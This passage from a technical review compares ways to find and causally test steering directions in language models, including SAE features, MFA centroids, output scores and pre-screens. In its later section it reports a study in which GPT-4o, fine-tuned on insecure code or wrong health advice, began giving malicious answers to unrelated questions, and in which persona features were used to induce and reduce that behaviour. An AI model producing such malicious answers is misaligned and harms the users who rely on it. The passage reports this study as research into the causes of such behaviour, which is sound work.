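The two RAVEL results suggest that centroids alone are enough, and that global directions alone are too. A single factor analyzer has the same centroid for every activation, so any information about the city has to be in its factors. Both can hold if, for example, the activations for cities in Asia form their own regions and also lie further along some direction than those for cities in Europe. The results don't favour either description, and they don't show that RAVEL needs local geometry. They do suggest that the MFA's lead over PCA comes from something other than the mixture, such as how factor analysis handles noise.

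On multiple choice, neither part works alone. If the benchmark's three kinds of altered question are equally common, a third of the answers should be right without any intervention, because one kind changes only the letters and not the position. The scores of 39 and 35 are close to this baseline.

The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had too few directions (25 or 50), which would be easy to check by giving it several hundred. PCA also uses one set of directions for all activations, and it scored 77.9 in Gemma and 74.3 in Llama. So the second test doesn't establish that the answer's position is a local variable, although Shafran and colleagues take it as support for locality.

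### Different training data

Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs for this experiment instead of reusing those from the steering experiment. They trained them on the benchmark's own training prompts, separately for each layer. For each task, they tried two numbers of regions and two numbers of loadings and reported the best combination. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, whose developers had trained them on general text without knowing the tasks.

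This gives the MFAs a large advantage. Activations on prompts about cities are likely to differ mainly in the city and its attributes, so even a simple method may find them. An SAE trained on general text has to spread its features over all the topics in that text. The mask also had far fewer options with MFAs. It first picked the most likely region and then chose between the region's identity and its local coordinates, whereas an SAE has tens of thousands of features.

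PCA is a fairer comparison, since Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also appear to have computed it from the task's data. The MFA beats it by 7 to 16 points on RAVEL and is roughly level with it on multiple choice. Mueller and colleagues attribute PCA's poor average on multiple choice to having only about 100 training examples, a shortage that should hurt an MFA even more. The largest MFA that Shafran and colleagues tried had 250 regions with 50 loadings each, or 12,750 vectors including the regions' means. The benchmark has 110 training questions with nine altered versions of each, which gives at most about 1,100 different prompts to learn from.

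The next step would be to run the benchmark with the MFAs trained on The Pile, which already exist for two layers of each model. Training small SAEs on the task prompts would complete the comparison. The results so far show that an MFA trained for a task can isolate some of that task's variables well, but not that a general-purpose MFA contains them. Someone searching for unknown concepts would need a general-purpose MFA that does.

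### Can separate features be changed separately?

RAVEL tests for side effects on two or three related facts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues looked for side effects more widely in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using their SAEs trained on labelled sentences. Most of the SAEs' features detected only one concept, so the researchers expected steering with a feature to change only that concept.

For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", they found the feature that correlated with it best and set that feature to five times its highest value. They then used classifiers at the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. A feature's *selectivity* is the size of its effect on the concept value it was chosen for, divided by the total size of its effects on the values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 1 means the intended effect is as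 large as all the side effects combined.

In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the type of SAE and the training data, so the total side effects were larger than the intended effect in every setting. TopK SAEs were more selective than ReLU SAEs throughout. But the total includes side effects on seven to nine other values. With eight of them, a selectivity of 0.5 means that the intended effect is four times as large as the average side effect. Even so, someone who wants to change only the subject of a sentence may well change its tense or sentiment too.

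To test whether interference between features inside the model could be the explanation, the researchers steered with two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. So two features can affect the same concepts without interacting. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "past tense" by 1, and another raises "past tense" by 3. Using both raises "past tense" by 4, the sum of their separate effects, but steering with the first feature still changes the tense along with the subject.

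If effects add up, an experimenter can predict the side effects of combining features, and might cancel some of them by subtracting a small amount of another feature. In the example, subtracting a third of the second feature would leave the tense unchanged. The researchers didn't try this, and it would require measuring every relevant concept separately.

Their sentences came from an artificial grammar and had only four labelled concepts, so the size of the problem in ordinary text is uncertain. They also chose features by what the features detect, which is a poor guide to what the features change, though they ran another version that chose features by gradients. Nobody seems to have run the same test on MFAs. Interpolation towards a centroid moves an activation in every direction at once, which is good reason to expect side effects there too.

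## Which cheap measurements predict that a candidate will steer?

Testing one candidate properly can take over a hundred generated texts, and a single SAE can supply more than 100,000 candidates. Researchers have therefore looked for quick measurements that indicate which candidates are worth testing. The best-supported one so far is to amplify a feature once and check how the model's next-token prediction changes. Measurements that involve no steering are even quicker, but most of them predict something narrower, such as how strongly a feature will need to be amplified.

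### The logit lens

We can estimate which tokens a decoder vector promotes without running the model. After its last layer, a language model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a matrix U to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step directly to a vector from an earlier layer:

ℓ(dᵢ) = Uᵀ LN(dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector and LN is the final normalisation. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that dᵢ would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. For one feature at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the top five are all versions of "hair", such as "Hair" and "hairs".

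The logit lens leaves out how later layers respond to the vector, so it tends to be less informative the earlier the layer. For instance, Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature steered towards the tower even though its top tokens were unrelated.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues used each feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens to measure whether the feature responds to those tokens in the text and whether amplifying the feature makes the model write them.

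For the input score, they took 20 to 100 passages that activate the feature strongly and found the token in each passage where its value is highest. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the top 20:

S_in = (peak tokens that are in the top 20) / (all peak tokens)

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. (The increase is ten times the highest value that any feature has on the prompt.) The researchers then find the most probable of the 20 tokens, and combine its probability p with its rank r in the whole vocabulary V:

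P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

On a neutral prompt, P(normal) is close to zero for most features, so one amplified pass is enough.

The rank barely affects the score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the formula multiplies the probability of even the 1,000th-ranked token by 0.996. The output score is therefore almost equal to the probability of the most likely token on the list, and a score of 0.01 means this token reaches a probability of about 1%.

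The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it makes the model complete the prompt "She saw a" with a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At a high strength, it makes the model repeat "school". The feature seems to indicate that the model has just read "primary", so amplifying it promotes the words that usually come next.

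Arad and colleagues measured 100 random features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were typically high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both tended to promote tokens that often appear with their top token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a feature whose top token was "contact" produced "lenses".

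A feature with a low output score may still be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute coherently to the output without always promoting the same tokens. For example, a politeness feature might promote "please" in one sentence and "would" in another. The output score uses a single prompt and a fixed list of tokens, so it could easily miss such a feature.

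### How much does filtering by output score help?

Arad and colleagues first steered with the random features on 50 short prompts and counted how many of each feature's top 20 tokens appeared in the text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of the set and raised the average by around 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. But this test is somewhat circular, because the output score also measures whether amplifying a feature produces those 20 tokens.

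Their test on AxBench is more convincing because a judge rates the text against a description of the concept. The table gives the steering scores for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
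| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the filtered scores with those in AxBench. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, rerunning the experiment raised the score by 0.247, and filtering added only 0.083.

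Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were so much higher. The order of averaging is another likely reason. They averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts and then took the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text first. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. So we shouldn't compare 0.546 with AxBench's scores for supervised methods, although their paper lists them in the same table and concludes that filtered SAEs are competitive.

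The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts, because the filter drops those whose features score too low. Arad and colleagues don't report how many were left. They also don't report scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 on the same subset, which would have shown whether the remaining concepts are easier for every method. Small subsets might explain why the score at layer 20 falls when the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

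Some independent evidence supports filtering features by output score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained their own SAEs on three models and scored them with AxBench's method. Selecting features by output score raised the average score by 71% to 80% over their own baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen found only a modest benefit, but they had already selected features by how well each one matched a tag. The output score therefore seems useful for choosing among many features, but it can't help much if we need one particular concept and its only feature scores badly.

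### Measuring how much the prediction changes

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative called Δ Token Confidence, which ignores which tokens become more likely. In the version they recommend, the measurement uses only the probability of the model's top token, before and after amplifying the feature:

ΔC = log p(top token, normal) − log p(top token, amplified)

If the top token has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.6 with the feature amplified, ΔC is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.1. The top token can differ between the two cases. A large change in either direction counts in the feature's favour because it shows that the feature strongly affects the prediction. The measurement requires one normal pass for all features, plus one amplified pass per feature.

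The average steering scores were:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Δ Token Confidence beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The average improvement of 52.52% reported in the paper seems to be a difference in percentage points. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, Δ Token Confidence improved on the baseline by 146% and the output score improved on it by 75%, a difference of 71 points. Averaging the three differences gives 52.52.

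Even the smaller figures may be too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues divided the features into tiers by the size of ΔC, steered with several tiers and kept the best one. They therefore used the compute-heavy steering test to choose the features that ΔC was supposed to identify without it. The advantage also varied between types of SAE. Δ Token Confidence came out ahead in 12 of 15 combinations of model and SAE type, but for one type on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score.

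This measurement works very well, which is a little surprising because it doesn't involve the concept. Presumably many features have almost no effect when amplified, and the measurement helps mostly by removing them. A feature that makes the model produce stray punctuation would also pass, so someone still has to check what changes in the output.

### Does an easily described SAE steer better?

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether interpretability predicts steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five SAE types, six sparsity levels and the three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model write a description of each feature and use it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. They then compared each SAE's average interpretability with its average steering score.

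Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the two rankings as the share of SAE pairs in the same order in both, minus the share in opposite orders. Before any feature selection, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. After selection by Δ Token Confidence, τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The confidence intervals before and after selection overlap (0.16 to 0.42 and −0.06 to 0.22), so the size of the drop is uncertain. Before selection, τ also varied with sparsity, from 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token to slightly negative among those with 520 or more. Interpretability may therefore help a little in choosing between sparse SAEs.

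The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether the best-described features *within* an SAE steer better. The evidence on input and output scores suggests they may not, since a description usually records what activates a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also argues that, for discovery methods in general, a stronger association between a feature and a behaviour need not mean a larger effect when we intervene.

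### Crowded features need less strength

We can learn something about steering from the SAE's weights alone. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded each feature is by averaging the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the 50 most similar ones in the dictionary. If two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also moves the activation 2 units along the other. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, this extra movement should reduce the steering strength needed.

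They tested this on refusal. For each model, they found features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text, and kept those that changed the output when amplified. They then steered with each feature at eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20, on 100 prompts, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

The table shows the rank correlation between crowding and this minimum strength. Negative numbers mean that more crowded features tended to need less strength. The first column includes only features that reached the target within the range tested, while the second also includes those that never did.

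| Model and layer | Features that reached the target | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
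| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Khan and colleagues emphasise the first column, but the second is more relevant to screening because we don't know in advance which features will fail. Its correlations are weak except for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and the larger SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B the relationship reversed, and crowded features were less likely to reach the target.

Crowding is also a poor predictor of the strength to use. A regression on crowding and two related measurements explained almost none of the variation in minimum strength for new features. The researchers attribute this partly to the coarse grid of strengths. For example, in Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

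What a feature's neighbours represent seems to matter for steering. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. All the features in this experiment were related to refusal, so their neighbours often were too. Steering with a randomly chosen feature that has many close neighbours might push the model towards several unrelated things.

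### Predicting side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict whether a feature steers cleanly. The study used 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan added the decoder vector once in a range of contexts and measured two properties of the result:

- **Stability** is high if the feature changes the logits in a similar way in every context. It is the average cosine similarity between the change in each context and the average change.
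- **Collateral** is the number of features in an SAE at a later layer whose values change by more than 0.05. Duan usually divides this by the size of the change in the logits, so that weak features don't look clean merely because they do nothing.

The predictors included how crowded the decoder vector is, how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, and the size of its logit-lens scores. For new features, a regression on the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.59 with stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the raw collateral count. Predictions from activation frequency alone were much worse.

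In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral, with a correlation of 0.47. This fits the explanation for why crowded features need less strength, which is that adding a vector also moves the activation along its neighbours. Neighbours that represent the target behaviour help, while any others produce side effects. Selecting crowded features because they are easy to steer with may therefore favour less precise ones.

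Duan then used the regression to choose from features that weren't used to fit it, and compared the ones it predicted to be cleanest with the ones it predicted to be messiest. In GPT-2 small, the clean group was better on both stability and collateral. In Pythia-70M, it was reliably better only on stability. In the two larger models, it was reliably better only on collateral, which was 26% lower in Llama but only 4% lower in Gemma.

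This method needs some steering first, because the regression must be trained on features with known side effects. After that, it can score more features without steering. The best predictor differed between models, so a regression trained on one model may not work on another.

A bigger limitation is the strength of the intervention. Duan added each decoder vector with a strength of 1, whereas Louapre needed about 8.5 to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower. Side effects at useful strengths could be quite different. In GPT-2 small, the clean group's advantage on collateral already weakened at a strength of 2. The experiment also measured only immediate changes inside the model and in its next-token prediction, so we don't know whether the clean features would produce better text.

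### How well labelled examples separate

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio of the labelled examples used to make a vector predicts how well it steers. This ratio is the separation between the two sets of examples relative to their scatter. They used 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, and six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured steerability by how quickly the model's preference for the target answer to a multiple-choice question rose with steering strength.

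The ratio correlated strongly with steerability, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the layer or the dataset. The average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the overall steering vector predicted steerability almost as well. The number of dimensions that the differences occupied predicted it poorly.

Part of the correlation could come from vector length. Other things being equal, a longer steering vector has a larger signal-to-noise ratio, and it changes the model's preference faster as the steering strength rises, unless the researchers first rescale the vectors. But the cosine measurement doesn't depend on length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

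*Predictable Steering* chooses where to steer using a similar statistic, d′, which measures how well the two sets separate along the steering direction. On five multiple-choice datasets, d′ reliably identified the best layer to steer in Gemma-2-9B's chat model.

These are the strongest correlations of any measurement here, but they apply to supervised vectors, and an SAE feature doesn't come with two labelled sets. One could use passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't, although this would measure how well the feature detects its concept, which is a poor guide to steering. These tests also used multiple-choice answers, so they didn't measure how well the steered models write.

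### How easily the model reacts

Another approach needs neither labels nor a description. It assumes that a model has to suppress small random disturbances, because superposition constantly creates interference between features. A direction the model uses should overcome this suppression at a lower strength than a random direction.

In preliminary experiments, researchers rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, keeping their length constant. They then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Difference-in-means vectors, such as one from English to Mandarin, had a strong effect after a small rotation. SAE features needed a much larger one and mostly behaved like random directions. (The random directions were differences between activations from unrelated texts, which have more effect than purely random vectors.)

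This counts against the view that SAE features are the units the model computes with, at least at these layers, but it is weaker evidence about steering in general. The researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma and Llama and layer 7 of Qwen. In Gemma, Arad and colleagues found output scores close to zero throughout the first half of the network, so we would expect most features there to do little when amplified. A change from English to Mandarin probably involves many features at once, and a single feature may contribute only a small part of it. It would be useful to repeat the test at later layers with features that have high output scores.

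A gradient gives a cheaper estimate of how the model will react. We choose an output, such as the log-probability of the word "baseball", and compute its gradient g with respect to the activation. Adding αdᵢ should then change that output by about

α g · dᵢ

Computing g takes one forward and one backward pass, and each feature then needs only a dot product, so this method can rank a whole dictionary almost at once. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* describes such attributions as local and specific to the intervention. They are accurate for small changes, but steering usually involves large ones. We also have to name the output in advance, so they suit a search for a known concept better than a search for unexpected ones.

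### Which measurements require steering?

The table sorts the measurements by how much steering they need for each new candidate.

| Measurement | Also needs | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | | |
| Crowding of decoder vectors | SAE weights | Strength needed for refusal, usually weakly |
| Interpretability score | A language model as judge | Which SAEs steer better, weakly and only before feature selection |
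| Duan's regression | Activation statistics, and a training set of steered features | Stability and collateral at low strength |
| Separation of labelled sets | Labelled examples | Steerability of supervised vectors |
| Gradient | One backward pass for all candidates, and a chosen output | Effects of small changes |
| **One steered pass** | | |
| Output score | Logit-lens tokens | Judged quality of steered text |
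| Δ Token Confidence | One normal pass for all candidates | Judged quality of steered text |
| **Several steered passes** | | |
| Sensitivity to rotation | A range of angles | Separates difference-in-means vectors from random ones |

Only the output score and Δ Token Confidence have evidence that selecting individual features with them improves the judged quality of the text. Both take little compute compared with generating text, and the output score takes about six seconds per feature on a single GPU. It makes sense to start with one of these two and use the weights or gradients mainly when the dictionary is too large to score every feature this way.

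### Could these measurements work for an MFA?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested a low-compute predictor of steering on MFA centroids or local offsets. The measurements that use a single steered pass would be the easiest to adapt. For example, we could interpolate towards a centroid once on a neutral prompt and calculate Δ Token Confidence as usual.

An output score would also require a list of tokens for each centroid. Applying the logit lens to the centroids might give similar lists for many of them, because every centroid includes the component that all activations share. Subtracting the average activation first should fix this.

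Local offsets are harder to score because the axes within a region are arbitrary, so scoring the ten loadings one at a time could miss a good direction that lies between them. We could look for the combination of loadings that changes the logits most. If we ignore the normalisation, moving by W_k v changes the logits by UᵀW_k v, so the best v of length 1 is the leading right singular vector of UᵀW_k. Rotating the loadings changes v but leaves the offset W_k v the same.

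An MFA also has its own statistics, such as a region's *responsibility mass*, which is its average responsibility over all activations, or roughly the share of activations that belong to it. This resembles an SAE feature's activation frequency, which on its own was a poor predictor of side effects in Duan's study. Responsibility mass may still be useful for removing regions with too few activations to give a reliable centroid.

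Another possibility is to compare a region's distance from the average activation m with its breadth, as in the signal-to-noise ratio for labelled sets:

‖μ_k − m‖² / tr(C_k)

The trace tr(C_k) is the region's total variance, which the MFA already provides. All regions share the same noise, so they differ in total variance only because of their loadings. A high ratio means that the region is compact and far from the average, so its centroid should represent its members well.

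However, this ratio could favour the wrong regions. The most compact regions may be those that contain a single token, such as "National". Steering towards one could make the model continue as if it had just written that token, much as the "primary" feature led to "school". Measuring the output would be a useful check on any statistic that describes only the region.

Much of the data for testing these ideas should already exist. Shafran and colleagues scored 250 centroids from each of 12 MFAs, so they could compare those 3,000 steering scores with the regions' mass, breadth and logit-lens tokens without generating new text. Adding Δ Token Confidence would take only one steered pass per centroid.

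## How should a pre-screen and a causal test be combined?

A pre-screen is a quick measurement that makes it practical to sort through thousands of candidate directions, but it is often wrong about individual ones. A full steering test is more reliable but takes far longer. Researchers can use the pre-screen to choose which candidates to test, then rely on the test alone to determine whether each one steers.

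### A procedure to follow

1. State the behaviour and how to measure it. "Mentions baseball" might mean an average concept score of at least 1 on unrelated instructions, with fluency no more than 0.2 below normal. Write this down before steering anything, along with the side effects that would rule a candidate out.
2. Divide the prompts into three sets: one for ranking candidates, one for choosing steering strengths and one for the final scores.
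3. Collect candidates. A public SAE is the easiest place to start if one exists for the model. An MFA with about 1,000 regions adds a manageable number of centroids. Both kinds can go on the same list, because they face the same test.
4. Rank the candidates. When the behaviour is known in advance, first keep those that respond more to texts that show it. This limit should be generous, since detection is a poor guide to steering. Then rank the rest with a measurement that uses one steered pass, such as the output score or Δ Token Confidence.
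5. Fix the cut-off before reading any steered text. The number of full tests you can afford is a reasonable basis.
6. Test the survivors on fresh prompts, with controls.
7. Describe the candidates that pass. Leaving descriptions until the end saves work, and it prevents an attractive label from influencing the choice.

The fresh prompts should differ in wording as well as content. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found features for particular names in the indirect object task. When the prompts changed, the features' effects on the answer weakened substantially, even where the features were still active on the right names. A test that only measured activation would have missed this weakening.

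### Ranking MFA regions with a few texts

With an MFA, we can look for regions that account for an unusually large share of a few texts of interest. First we average each region's responsibility over all the tokens in those texts. Then we divide by the region's responsibility mass, which is the same average over ordinary text:

ratio for region k = (average r_k in the chosen texts) / (average r_k in ordinary text)

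For example, suppose we choose 20 sentences about baseball, with 400 tokens in total. Three of the regions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Region | Chosen texts | Ordinary text | Ratio | Equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Sports reports | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 100 | 16 |
| A rare surname | 0.0025 | 0.00001 | 250 | 1 |

Ranking regions by responsibility alone would put commas first, because they are common in any text. Ranking by the ratio avoids this but puts the surname first because of a single token. Also requiring a region to account for at least five tokens puts sports reports first.

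This requires a little supervision, because someone has to choose the 20 sentences. It still needs much less labelling than a difference in means, because ordinary text replaces the examples without the concept. The same approach works for SAE features if we compare average feature values.

Texts unlike the training data will also produce a ranking, so it is worth checking first that their density p(x) is not very low.

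A high ratio means only that the region detects something in the texts. The sports region could be detecting match reports in general, or the past tense, so it should go through the one-pass output measurement like any other candidate.

### What a screen saves and what it loses

The following example is hypothetical except for the size of the test. Shafran and colleagues generated 112 completions of at most 50 tokens for each candidate.

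Suppose that 500 of 10,000 candidates steer well, and that the screen passes 80% of these and 10% of the others.

| | Steer well | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Pass the screen | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Fail the screen | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

About 30% of the candidates that pass the pre-screen are good, compared with 5% of all candidates. At 5,600 tokens per candidate, the pre-screen cuts testing from 56 million tokens to about 7.6 million. It also cuts the number of texts for the judge to rate from 1.12 million to about 151,000, which may save more money than generating fewer tokens.

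The screen also takes GPU time. Arad and colleagues' output score takes six seconds per feature, so scoring 10,000 features would occupy one GPU for about 17 hours.

The saving depends heavily on the two pass rates. If the screen passed 60% of the good candidates and 30% of the others, 3,150 would go on to the test, and fewer than 10% of them would be good. Testing would still take less than a third of the original tokens, but the screen would discard 200 good candidates.

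How much such losses matter depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a varied collection of working controls can lose 100 out of 500 with little harm. But if only one candidate represents the concept we need, an 80% pass rate means a one-in-five chance of losing it and concluding that the dictionary has nothing suitable.

We can estimate how many good candidates the screen missed by testing a random sample of the rejects, and no other part of the procedure can show this. In the first example, a sample of 200 rejects should include two or three good ones. If it included ten, good candidates would be as common among the rejects as they were before screening, and the screen would be worthless. The test takes another 1.1 million tokens.

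### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report numbers for each stage in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study at OpenAI. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer.

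| Stage | Features left |
|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 2.1 million |
| Largest average increase in value after fine-tuning | 1,000 |
| Most malicious answers when steered at one fixed strength | 40 |
| Most malicious answers at a strength chosen for each feature | 10 |

Steering with these ten features made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering against them made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The researchers worked out what the features represented only after these tests. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and several others were related to sarcasm.

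Splitting the test into two steps cut the number of feature and strength combinations from 15,000 to 1,600. The researchers tried 1,000 features at one strength and then 40 features at 15 strengths, instead of all 1,000 at every strength. The first step can miss a feature that works only at a much lower or higher strength.

The ranking was useful for cutting millions of features to 1,000, but keeping only the top 100 would have lost six of the final ten, which were at positions 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Because the sweep stopped at 1,000, we can't tell how many good features were further down.

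The ranking also depended on prompts already known to bring out the behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried replacing these prompts with examples from the fine-tuning data, which would be available even if nobody had noticed a problem. The four strongest features ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would therefore have found the main features this way, but would still have needed a way to choose what to measure in the steering test.

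The study's main weakness as a template for the procedure is that it used the same 44 prompts for the ranking and the steering test, so some features may have passed because they suit those prompts. The researchers used a wider set of prompts to compare what the features do, and found differences. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

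### Strengths and side effects

AxBench chooses the best steering strength on some prompts and reports its score on others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead took the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, then measured how malicious the answers were. Their rule sets the strength without using the maliciousness score, so it gives less of an advantage to a feature that happens to do well at one strength.

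*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up study that includes Gemma 2 9B, kept the 10% limit but chose the strength that gave the highest misalignment rate within it. Selecting the strength this way makes it more important to compute the final score on a fresh set of responses.

It also helps to test the whole range of steering strengths, in both directions. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that uses flashes of light in Antarctic ice to predict which direction a neutrino came from. One feature tended to have higher values on brighter events. Setting it to zero increased the error in the predicted direction by 15.0 degrees on bright events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones.

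Turning the feature up also increased the error, which was smallest at the feature's natural value. Since any change to the feature did damage, the earlier result alone doesn't show that the model uses brightness to work out direction. A steering vector for a language model could likewise look effective just because it damages the text, if its effect were measured by something like a drop in correct answers.

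Side effects should be measured separately at the same steering strength. One can run a standard question-answering test, check fluency on neutral prompts, and have the judge rate the steered texts for several other concepts. If steering towards baseball also raises the scores for football and athletics, the candidate is better labelled "sport" than "baseball".

### Random vectors and unrelated candidates

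The simplest control is a random vector that moves the activation as far as the candidate does. Its length should match that of αdᵢ for an SAE feature, or that of α(μ − x) at each token for interpolation towards a centroid. The strength should be chosen by the same procedure for controls and candidates, so that both have the same opportunity to benefit from a lucky choice.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control, since models respond less to them than to differences between real activations. Stronger controls are unrelated SAE features or centroids of other regions, chosen to be active about as often as the candidate being tested. For a local offset, a random combination of loadings from the same region would show whether the effect depends on the particular direction or whether any movement within the subspace would produce it.

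In the neutrino study, the best-validated feature detected bright events with little noise. Removing it changed the average directional error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features with similar activation frequencies, so the feature had almost no effect of its own on the predicted direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had found and validated it on separate data, and it was still active on the right events in further checks, so a wrong label doesn't explain the small effect.

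A second output, trained to predict the size of the model's error, did use the feature. A candidate can therefore fail a causal test for one behaviour and pass it for another. It would be fairer to report the failure as specific to the behaviour and prompts tested than to conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Removal as well as addition

Adding a candidate tests whether it can produce the behaviour. Removing it from texts that already show the behaviour tests whether the model depends on it there. For an SAE feature, we clamp the value to zero. For a local offset in an MFA, we can subtract W_k ẑ_k, which moves the activation to the middle of its region along the loadings. Regions have no equally natural "off" setting. One option would be to subtract the difference between the centroid and the average activation m, which leaves the local offset in place:

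x′ = x − (μ_k − m)

Removing a candidate that works when added may have little effect, because the model has other ways to get the same result. In Munigety's experiment, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name averaged 3.73 logits. Removing a name feature reduced it by 0.7 logits, in the way the feature's label predicted. But the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen such features removed at once, so the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

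The name features that responded most selectively tended to have the weakest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. That result comes from one small model and one task, so the size of the correlation may not generalize. It is one more reason not to rank candidates solely by how selectively they detect a concept.

If removing a direction has little effect, that is not a serious problem for someone who only wants to steer the model. A vector that reliably makes the model write about baseball is useful even if the model normally has several other ways of producing the topic. A weak removal effect is more serious for someone who wants to suppress a behaviour or claims to have found how the model produces it.

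### Success through a pathway the model doesn't use

An intervention can also work by setting off a part of the model that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output therefore always equals the input. The third unit carries the information. The first unit also contains x, but the output does not depend on it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

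Now suppose we want to make the network treat the input 1 as if it were 5. The obvious way is to copy the third unit from the run on 5, which changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5) and gives an output of 5. But we can also copy the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the first two units. The projections of the two activations differ by 4/√2, so the copy adds

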